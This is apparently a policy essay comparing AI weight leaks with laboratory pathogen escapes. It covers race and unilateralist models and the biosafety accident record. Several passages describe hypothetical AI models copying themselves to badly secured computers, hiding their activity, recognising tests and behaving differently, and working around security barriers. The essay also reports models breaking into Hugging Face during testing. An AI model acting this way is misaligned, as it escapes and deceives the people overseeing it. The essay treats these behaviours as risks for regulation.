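Two invented accidents illustrate the comparison. In the first, a technician catches a modified flu virus through a torn glove, feels fine and takes the train home. If each infected person infects two others and each round of infection takes three days, then after ten rounds, or thirty days, 2,047 people have caught the virus, including the technician.

A virus that leaks from a laboratory can spread through ordinary contact between people, but it makes some of them ill. Doctors see the patients, and other laboratories can sequence the virus and notice unusual features. These people don't work for the laboratory that leaked it or need its cooperation. Health officials can then isolate patients and trace their contacts while others work on a vaccine. They may fail, as with COVID-19, but they have something to look for and established ways to slow the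 spread.

In the second accident, an AI company leaves a server badly secured and an intruder copies a model's weights. If the file is one terabyte and the connection carries a gigabit per second, copying it takes a little over two hours. The company still has the original, so nothing appears to be missing. Its network records might show the transfer if somebody checks them, but probably nobody outside the company notices.

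The stolen model file does no harm until someone loads it onto suitable computers, which for a frontier model means expensive specialised chips. But the thief can make unlimited copies, remove the model's safety training and pass the result on. A cloud company that rents out the chips may see heavy use without knowing which model is running. The first public sign of the theft could be a wave of computer break-ins at other companies, and it might be hard to connect these attacks to the stolen model.

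If the model copied itself, the accident would be more like a flu outbreak. The model could find a badly secured computer, move there and repeat the process without anyone stealing it. It would still need enough computing power to run, which is much scarcer than people who can catch flu. But unlike a virus, it might deliberately hide its activity.

Compulsory reporting matters even more for AI than for pathogens, because patients reveal a virus leak whether or not the laboratory admits to it, while only the developer may know about a model leak. And because so little can be done after the weights are stolen, most of the effort has to go into stopping a theft before it is complete. If a rule limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, for example, the same theft would take more than nine days, which would give a security team a reasonable chance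 of noticing.

### Seven properties and what they mean for rules

The table compares the two hazards on the properties that matter most for regulation.

| Property | Dangerous pathogen | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and spread | Multiplies in hosts, who are everywhere | Anyone with the file can copy it, but running it takes suitable chips |
| Reversibility | Outbreaks sometimes die out, and sometimes the microbe stays for good | Easy to withdraw from the developer's servers, nearly impossible once others have the weights |
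| Danger during research | Begins when the microbe exists | Grows with the model's abilities and its access to other systems |
| Recognising the hazard beforehand | Fairly easy for known microbes, hard for engineered ones | Hard, though tests are cheap and quick |
| Physical containment | Sealed rooms, filters and suits | Mostly limits on networks and permissions |
| Commercial value | Little in the microbe itself | The hazardous thing is the product |
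| Pursuit of goals | None, though it evolves | Can plan, and can work around obstacles |

The likeness Carlsmith had in mind is that AI and pathogens can both copy themselves, which supports his conclusion that prevention is easiest before the first escape. But AI needs chips to run, and this gives regulators a second chance to contain it that virologists don't have with a virus. A government could require cloud companies to check who rents very large amounts of computing, whereas it cannot ration the people available for a virus to infect. How long such checks remain useful depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs.

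Whether a developer can withdraw an AI model depends on where its weights are. A company that keeps them on its own servers can withdraw a faulty model in minutes, but nobody can withdraw an epidemic. The nearest equivalent of a laboratory leak is therefore losing control of the weights through theft, escape or deliberate publication. Launching a chatbot is easier to reverse, so regulators who treat the launch as irreversible will apply their strictest checks at the wrong stage.

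AI and pathogens are most alike in that both can be dangerous during research. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. However, the danger from a model depends heavily on whether it can run programs or reach the internet, while a sample of plague is dangerous whatever software the laboratory uses. An AI rule should therefore cover the experiment as well as the model. Under the US biosafety manual, laboratories already choose precautions for both the microbe and the procedure.

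List-based rules are harder to apply to AI because regulators must recognise a hazard before they can list it. They can list plague because it has killed people for centuries, but a new model has no such record. In the comments on his post, Manheim claimed that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and that even deployment is a poor test for later misuse. He said that biology at least has accepted methods for getting answers, even if they are expensive. Another commenter had pointed out that an immunologist, asked whether a new vaccine would cause an autoimmune reaction, would recommend laboratory tests and then trials.

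This contrast is a bit too favourable to biology. It applies to vaccines, which researchers can test on volunteers, but nobody can ethically expose people to a modified flu virus to see whether it spreads. An AI company can run thousands of tests on an isolated copy of a model over a weekend. But passing them doesn't prove the model is safe, because testers may not think of the right task or know how to bring out an ability. Regulators would need something like Canada's risk-based licences, and officials who can tell when a developer's tests are too easy. An amount of computing can serve as a rough trigger for those checks, but not as a measure of danger.

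The principle of physical containment applies to AI, but the specific procedures used for pathogens do not. An inspector can check a gauge to confirm that air is flowing into a laboratory, but no single measurement can confirm that a model's permissions are secure, because the weakness may be one line in millions of lines of code. A perfectly isolated model would also be useless for much of the work its developer wants from it, while a virologist can do nearly everything inside a safety cabinet. However, a government could find the data centres that train frontier models more easily than a small biology laboratory, because they are large and use enormous amounts of electricity. Inspecting them would require people trained in computer security.

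Commercial value is perhaps the biggest practical difference. Very few people want to own a more dangerous flu virus, and companies make their money from the vaccine. The abilities that make an AI model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. A model that is good at finding flaws in software, for example, can help to repair them or to break in. Strict rules on AI therefore cost more and meet richer opponents. The United States regulates engineered pathogens mainly by controlling federal research money, which would have little influence on companies funded by private investment and sales. Licensing might have more influence, because a company that lost its licence would lose its income. But the same income makes it tempting for governments to let a careless company carry on.

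Experience with pathogens prepares regulators least for the last difference, the pursuit of goals. A virus can evolve to evade immunity, but it can't plan a way past a barrier. An AI agent with a task to finish may treat a security barrier as an obstacle to get around, whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does. It may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Laboratory staff sometimes clean up before an inspection they know about, but the pathogens don't change their behaviour for it. AI inspectors would have to allow for both staff and models doing so. They would need to monitor models during ordinary work as well as in tests, and use containment that still holds when a model looks for a way out.

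Because AI systems can have goals, developers can also try to train them to respect limits, which virologists cannot do with a virus. Barnett expects people to shape AI systems deliberately and select the ones they can trust. A model successfully trained to respect limits would help to contain itself. But regulators would need good evidence that the training had worked before they could relax the outer containment, and a model's good behaviour in a test it recognised would be poor evidence.

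## What it means to say that careless actors are the most dangerous

The case for regulation depends on who is likely to cause a disaster, as well as on how closely AI resembles pathogens. The claim that careless actors are the most dangerous is a common argument rather than one author's thesis, and writers who come close to it say something slightly different. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls malicious actors the clearest example of how one individual can cause devastation, but adds that recklessness "can be equally dangerous", which is a weaker claim. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov) argues that people who worry about AI pay too little attention to disasters caused by extreme incompetence. That claim is about which dangers people neglect rather than which are greatest, and incompetence is different from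 carelessness.

### Care, skill and intent

An actor can have almost any combination of care, skill and intent, as some hypothetical cases show. Even an attacker may or may not take care to limit harm to the target.

| Intent | Skill | Care | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | High | High | A leading AI company keeps a new model offline until outside testers have spent a month looking for ways it could escape, and misses its launch date |
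| No harm | High | Low | Another leading company lets a new model rewrite the company's security software because the engineers are busy |
| No harm | Low | High | A start-up realises that it can't secure its servers and cancels its most ambitious model |
| No harm | Low | Low | A hobbyist downloads a model, strips out its safety training and leaves it running online over a weekend |
| Harm | High | High | A spy agency builds an AI agent to shut down one enemy power station, and checks that it can't spread further |
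| Harm | High | Low | A rival agency skips that check, and its agent shuts down hospitals in six countries |
| Harm | Low | Low | A man with a grudge asks a chatbot how to poison a reservoir, boasts about it online and is soon in custody |

Only organisations with great skill and a lot of money can train a frontier model at present, so an accident in AGI research would probably come from a sophisticated actor. Sophisticated actors can also be careless, like the company with the busy engineers.

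A single disaster can also involve both carelessness and malice. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that publishes an AI system with biological abilities, hoping to speed up research and save lives. Somebody else then uses it to develop a bioweapon. Stopping either the careless team or the malicious weapon maker would have prevented the disaster. If we count it only as an attack, we miss that a rule on publication could have prevented it.

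### Three claims in one slogan

Someone who says that careless actors are the most dangerous might mean that they cause more accidents, that they cause more expected harm, or that they are easier to regulate. The claim about accidents is nearly true by definition, since a deliberate attack isn't an accident and precautions exist to prevent accidents. A government can't use it to decide whether to worry more about accidents or attacks.

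For that, one needs the expected harm, which for a group of similar actors is

number of actors × yearly chance that each causes a disaster × size of the disaster.

Suppose 50 careless laboratories each have a 2% chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. On average, they cause one accident and 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that two groups of attackers each have a 0.5% chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills 10 million. On average, they carry out one attack per century, which works out to 100,000 deaths a year. In this example, attacks cause a hundred times as many expected deaths as accidents, even though they are a hundred times less common.

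Probably few people want to cause a catastrophe, but some do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves (quoted in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*). He contrasts them with a much larger population who mostly want things like money, power and comfort. Careless developers would come mainly from this larger group.

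The size of the disaster matters just as much, and here AGI may differ from pathogens. An attacker can choose a very harmful pathogen and release it in several airports at once, while an accident releases whatever the laboratory was studying. The average biological attack might therefore be much worse than the average accident, though many attackers would bungle it. If an AGI escapes human control, the damage probably depends more on what the system can do and what it pursues than on whether somebody released it deliberately. If each accident in the example also killed 10 million people, the careless laboratories would cause 10 million expected deaths a year, a hundred times as many as the attackers. So somebody could reasonably think that attacks are the greater danger in biology and accidents the greater danger in AGI research.

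Even if careless actors are easier to regulate, regulating them may not be the best use of effort. In the original example, rules that prevent three quarters of the accidents save 750 expected lives a year, while a police operation that stops 1% of the attacks saves 1,000. A government might still begin with the accidents, because it knows how to inspect a laboratory and may not know how to find the attackers. But that reason is about cost and practicality, and it would hold even if careless actors were the smaller danger.

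### Why the least careful actor may decide the outcome

Ten disasters count as ten times as bad as one in a calculation of expected harm. If the first disaster might be irreversible, people also want to know the probability of at least one.

If n developers each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, this is about 10% for five developers and 64% for fifty. The developers are equally careful in both cases, so the risk is higher only because there are more of them.

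Developers' mistakes may not be independent, since they read the same research and hire each other's staff. In the extreme case, all fifty rely on one safety method that has a 2% chance of failing for everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is then only 2%, but a failure would cause fifty disasters at once. In a mixed case, there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that causes a disaster at every developer, and each developer also has a separate 1% chance of causing one by its own mistake. Each developer's total risk is still about 2%, and the chance of at least one disaster is 40%. If errors are correlated, the formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one disaster, but several disasters are more likely to happen together.

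Developers also differ in how careful they are. If 49 developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and a 50th has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 24%. Making the 49 perfectly safe only lowers it to 20%, while stopping the reckless one lowers it to 5%. A regulator should therefore spend most of its time on the least careful developer, if it can tell which one that is.

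These calculations assume that careful developers cannot contain a disaster caused by someone else. They might be able to, perhaps by using their own AI systems, but Byrnes doubts it, partly because responsible developers would be reluctant to use those systems aggressively enough.

### The unilateralist's curse

A careless actor who underestimates a danger can decide the outcome even when everybody means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Although the group's judgement was mostly sound, the member who saw the least danger decided for everyone.

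Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

In the mathematical model, each of N actors could go ahead with a project alone, and wants to do so only if it would be good for the world. None of them knows the project's true value, so each estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to make an estimate too low as too high.

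Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the actors' errors in estimating that value are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor has about a 16% chance of making an error greater than 1 and wrongly going ahead. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is then 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

Australia had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have imported them. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported some, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

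The actors in the model are all equally careful, but whoever happens to make the biggest error looks reckless afterwards. Punishing that actor does little to make the next project safer, because somebody else may make the biggest error there. Real carelessness does increase the risk. If sloppier research makes one actor's errors typically twice as large, its chance of wrongly going ahead rises from 16% to 31%.

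One remedy is for actors to share what they know before they decide. Another is for each actor to require a higher estimate of a project's value before going ahead, because an actor who alone wants to proceed has probably made a mistake. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. But this second remedy depends on the most confident actor doubting its own estimate.

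Bostrom and colleagues also suggest letting the group decide, or giving the decision to one of its members, even if that member is chosen for being the tallest. In the example with five actors, letting one arbitrary person decide cuts the chance of a harmful project from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote cuts it to about 3%. The pause in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference was a group decision of this kind. A licensing authority would also replace many separate decisions with one. But if every country has its own authority, the curse applies between countries, because the country that thinks best of a project is the most likely to allow it.

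The curse can also work in reverse. If a safety treaty needs every country to ratify it, the country with the lowest opinion of the treaty can block it for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra rashness helped. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession about mavericks against the whole argument.

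History is a weaker guide to AGI and engineered pathogens, because most of those mavericks risked harm that others could later repair or live with.

The model also has limits. If developers share a mistaken belief, a majority vote will not correct it. And in the model everyone cares only about the common good, whereas an AI company profits from going ahead. If profit pushes all five estimates up by half a unit, the chance that at least one actor proceeds with the harmful project rises from 58% to 84%, and the chance that a majority vote approves it rises from 3% to 17%. This supports a suggestion that Bostrom and colleagues discuss, that the vote might include people the project would affect as well as those able to carry it out.

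### Racing to the precipice

A developer can also understand the danger and still skimp on safety to beat a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

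A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/µ. The downside is the extra chance of disaster if the team wins, which is ε/n for n equally matched teams. The two balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

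Here are the chances of disaster that the model's formulas give when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals and more information both make the race more dangerous here. A team that knows a rival is close behind can see that a little less caution could decide the race, while an uninformed team can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Lower enmity makes the race safer. Halving it cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

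Adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, however, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

In the versions of the model where teams know their own capabilities, the most capable team always wins, so any disaster comes from the most sophisticated developer. That developer was careless because of the competition, not because it misunderstood the risk. Teaching it about the danger would change nothing, while a rule that forced every team to keep the same high safety level would remove the reason to skimp on safety. The result on information also suggests that publishing how capable each company's unreleased systems are could intensify a race, although the model gives no reason to keep accidents secret.

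### Where the race model falls short

The model has a single race, one winner and no government, and enmity limits how much worse a disaster can be than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes that last assumption. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning. If the harm is great enough, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. If it is smaller, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the trailing state keeps racing. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race.

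In practice, governments act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. A government that underestimates the danger will race even when pausing would serve it better, so misjudgement and competition can reinforce each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

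*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

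The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. A separate test of people's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If that move was unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled, other things being equal. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. All these patterns come from exploratory analysis after the original predictions failed. The game put only the player at risk, while an AGI accident could harm everyone.

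Still, the experiment suggests that carelessness is partly a reaction to other people, so one reckless developer could raise the risk at other companies as well as adding its own. The formula for independent actors leaves out this effect. The experiment also suggests that carelessness is partly a habit, since players whose first choice was unsafe were more likely to make unsafe choices later.

Competition doesn't always make people less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change how competition affects safety. For example, a company that had to pay for the damage its models caused would have more to lose by rushing.

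Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, makes a more basic objection in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025. He says too many of the people involved want to race for him to accept that everyone would rather slow down but feels forced to compete. The heads of several AI companies have since asked for regulation, so some of them may be more reluctant to race than he thought. A reluctant company might welcome a rule that slows its rivals equally, but an enthusiastic one would have to be made to follow it, and inspectors would need to check that it did.

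## Whether accidents or attacks are the greater danger in biology

Biologists have had accidents with dangerous microbes for more than a century, and a few people have used microbes as weapons, so researchers can compare accidents with attacks in biology, which they can't yet do in AI. The evidence is incomplete because a laboratory that admits to an accident may lose its funding, and a government or terrorist group will hide any attempt to build a biological weapon.

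### How often laboratories have accidents

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched journals, accident databases and outbreak reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 people who had caught an infection through laboratory work, eight of whom died. They also found 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped its containment, including 12 in which it got out of the laboratory altogether.

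Most of these infections had little to do with pandemics. A common type of *Salmonella* caused half of them, and 109 of those came from one outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 US states. Only three infections involved pathogens from the most dangerous of the four risk groups.

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections to procedural errors. This is weaker evidence for the claim about carelessness than it may seem, because the category includes suspected breaches as well as confirmed ones, and poor training as well as reckless habits like sniffing a dish of bacteria. Someone who misuses a safety cabinet because they were never taught to use it has made a procedural error without being careless, although their employer may have been. Of the 16 escapes, ten came from procedural errors, one came from leaking pipes, and five have no stated cause.

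The largest escape happened in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which had been using expired disinfectant. It infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a bacterial disease. A rule that covered only research would not have applied, because the factory was manufacturing a product.

A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted 712 infections from 2000 to 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review. The three additional years can hardly explain so large a difference, so much of it probably comes from how the two teams searched. Clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, had 227 infections and five deaths, not far behind the 276 infections and eight deaths in research laboratories.

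Canadian law requires laboratories to report accidents, so Canada's figures give some idea of how much these searches miss. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada over the whole period they studied. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) records nine reported in six years. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries have such a requirement.

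Compulsory reports also show that most accidents harm nobody. Canadian laboratories reported 928 events from 2016 to 2022, of which only 361 were confirmed exposures (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*). In the United States, the CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which led to a death or spread to anyone else (*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*).

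Most of the nine infected Canadians were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so the typical known accident happens to a professional. This doesn't mean that experience makes people careless, since most people who handle pathogens for a living are presumably well trained.

The fullest list of human-caused exposures to the most dangerous pathogens is in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, by Manheim and Lewis (2022). (David Manheim also objects to comparing AI with biology.) They included only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and found 71 events. Their search was not systematic, but it covered news stories and government records as well as journals. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71.

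Only six of the 71 events were deliberate, even counting alleged weapons tests on people in Iraq and North Korea. Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that accidents really are the most common type of event, but they think it much less likely that accidents are the most worrying type.

### Four accidents

In May 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in northeast China and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union, and then spread around the world. H1N1 had disappeared from people in 1957. Flu viruses keep mutating as long as they circulate, but the 1977 virus was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so it had probably spent the years in between in a freezer. It infected millions of people, mostly those too young to have been exposed to it before, and their illness was usually mild. The excess deaths were mainly among older people, and estimates of the worldwide total vary too widely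 for any single figure to be much use.

Most researchers now accept that people reintroduced the virus, but they still disagree about how. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident. Western scientists avoided the subject for the sake of Cold War cooperation, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The leading explanations are a laboratory accident and a live vaccine trial in which the weakened virus began to spread. Many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of vaccine research. Manheim and Lewis also consider deliberate release a reasonable theory.

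In April 1976, experts at a World Health Organization meeting urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain, because the vaccine virus might spread (*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*). If a vaccine trial caused the 1977 outbreak, researchers gave people the virus on purpose rather than letting it escape from a laboratory. They would still have meant well and taken too little precaution, so the outbreak probably counts as carelessness whether it began with a trial or a laboratory escape.

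Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox in 1978 and became the last person recorded to have died of it. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and apparently never entered the laboratory. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had most likely travelled through a service duct, but several experts disagreed, and a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law.

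The following year, workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk that produced anthrax for weapons took a clogged filter out of an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew spores over the surrounding district. Soviet reports gave 66 deaths and witnesses about 105, and the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit to the accident for thirteen years.

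The Sverdlovsk release is hard to classify. It was as careless as any on record, but it happened at a plant that existed to make an illegal weapon. Any competent inspector would have noticed the missing filter, but the Soviet Union would never have let an outsider in.

The SARS virus escaped from laboratories three times after the 2003 epidemic ended. It infected one person in Singapore and one in Taiwan, and neither passed it on. In Beijing in 2004, two researchers caught it and an outbreak of around ten people followed (counts differ). The mother of one of the researchers died. Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three escapes to procedural errors. There have been no known cases of SARS since the Beijing outbreak.

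If COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident, it could outweigh all of this, but its origin remains in dispute. Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, cite a 2024 survey in which most experts thought a natural origin likely, while about a fifth thought another origin more likely than not. Any comparison of accidents with attacks therefore has to leave COVID-19 out.

### The attacks, and why there have been so few

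The deadliest biological attacks on record were Japan's in China during the Second World War. Japanese forces spread plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases, and killed at least tens of thousands of people.

No biological attack since has come close. Rhodesia's government probably used anthrax against rebels in the late 1970s. The outbreak infected thousands of people and killed at least 82, though some researchers still dispute its cause. In 1984, members of a religious community in the United States put *Salmonella* on restaurant salad bars to keep people from voting in a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

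Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with far more money than most terrorist groups, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. The attempts failed because the cult never obtained effective strains. Outsiders learned of these attempts only when police investigated the cult after it used the nerve gas sarin. Some failed attacks are therefore probably missing from the record, as small accidents are.

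In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and other targets, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. US investigators concluded that the sender was a scientist at a biodefence laboratory who had taken the anthrax from his workplace. He had the training and access that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, biosecurity practitioners gave Olvera several reasons why attacks are so rare. Biological weapons are hard to make and poorly suited to most purposes, while bombs are cheaper and more predictable. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and a government that vaccinates its own people first will give the plan away.

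Few people have both the skill and the motive to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, and that hardly any of the recipients want to kill people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed still worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, because somebody like a disgruntled virologist is much more likely to succeed. Their view goes against the slogan that the danger comes from careless people rather than sophisticated ones.

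Nobody knows how many people could carry out an attack if they wanted to. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone. The other estimated 40 to 70, believing it was much harder to turn a sequence into a working virus and to hide months of work from colleagues.

Some of the practitioners' reasons are likely to last longer than others. Somebody who wants to win a war or an election has no use for a disease that spreads everywhere. But uncontrolled spread appeals to the few people who want to kill as many others as possible. Only the difficulty of an attack deters them, and better technology could reduce that difficulty.

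### The case that attackers matter more

Williams and colleagues report predictions from a tournament for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. On average, the superforecasters expected 0.68 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, one attack of that size by a state, and one by a group or individual acting without a state. That is about three attacks for every escape, which would be a change from the past. No known biological attack since 1975 has killed 1,000 people, but the 1977 flu probably did. Williams and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that such long-range forecasts of rare events are accurate.

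Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes the strongest statement of this view in two forum posts. In the first, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he says he is mainly concerned with catastrophes that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He would divide up the risk of anything that killed more than 100 million people in much the same way. He gives these estimates in the second post.

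| Source of the risk | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents by well-intentioned scientists | about 5% | 1–10% |
| State weapons programmes | about 15% | 5–25% |
| Terrorists and other non-state attackers | about 80% | 65–95% |

He calls the numbers uncertain, says they rest partly on "vibes and heuristics", and asks readers not to take them too literally. They also leave out AI systems that attack people on their own initiative, which he thinks might matter more than all three groups.

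His main reason is that a pathogen far worse than anything in nature is hard to make by accident. Scientists who do gain-of-function research usually want to know what a natural virus might do next, so, unlike an attacker, they have no reason to combine every harmful property they can think of. The one exception he knows of is mirror bacteria, which some scientists were planning to create for legitimate reasons before others recognised that the bacteria could be catastrophic. He keeps the 5% in case there are more surprises of this kind.

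He attributes the rarity of terrorist attacks mostly to the limits of technology, and thinks many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the estimate of 80% depends on what people would do with means they don't yet have. Nobody can refute it from the record of past attacks either, since a single success could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

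Carelessness accounts for more of the risk in these estimates than the 5% suggests. Snyder-Beattie thinks governments are about as unlikely to use a catastrophic biological weapon on purpose as they are to use a nuclear one. He therefore expects more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to come from accidental or unauthorised release, which is at least 12 percentage points of the total risk. If most of that share is accidental rather than unauthorised, accidents of all kinds make up roughly a sixth of the total.

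Ashish Jha worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate programme, and this has already happened at least twice. The US weapons programme had 423 recorded infections among its staff from 1943 to 1969, according to Manheim and Lewis. In 1971 a Soviet smallpox test on an island in the Aral Sea infected people on a passing ship, who took the disease home. Three people died, and the authorities quarantined thousands and vaccinated more than 50,000 to stop the outbreak.

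His threshold of 100 million deaths also matters, because COVID-19 killed far fewer people and another pandemic of that size would not reach it. He accepts that gain-of-function research might produce something about as bad as a natural pandemic, and a flu pandemic can kill millions. Someone could agree with all his figures and still think that careless research is a leading cause of smaller disasters.

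### The case for more attention to accidents

In August 2026 GovAI argued that policymakers should pay more attention to biosafety, while agreeing that accidents usually do less damage than misuse. It expects more people to attempt ambitious experiments as AI makes advanced biology easier, which would lead to more accidents even if each experiment is as safe as before.

The number of known maximum-containment laboratories has also grown from only a few in the 1980s. By 2022 there were about 69 in 26 countries, including some under construction, according to Williams and colleagues. By one 2021 index, only six of those countries had rules on oversight of research with especially dangerous pathogens or other research that could be misused.

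GovAI is particularly concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as poorly funded laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers, whose intentions are harmless or unclear but who handle dangerous materials at the edge of the usual safety rules or outside them. They hardly appear in the accident record, but the record comes mostly from universities, hospitals and government laboratories, which have somebody to report accidents to. A hobbyist who caught an infection at home might never learn its source.

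GovAI has four main proposals. Developers would ask users for proof that they meet biosafety standards before giving them access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would collect reports of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology. Insurers, investors and grant-makers would check a laboratory's safety before backing it. Automated laboratories would have containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

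Some biosafety measures would also hinder attackers. A laboratory that tracks its samples and controls access to them is less likely to lose a vial by accident, and more likely to notice an employee taking one. But GovAI doesn't propose biosafety as a substitute for measures aimed directly at the worst attacks.

### Which claim about careless actors the record supports

Good evidence supports the claim that careless actors cause more incidents than malicious ones. Accidents outnumber attacks by more than ten to one in Manheim and Lewis's list, and the true ratio is probably higher because small accidents are under-reported.

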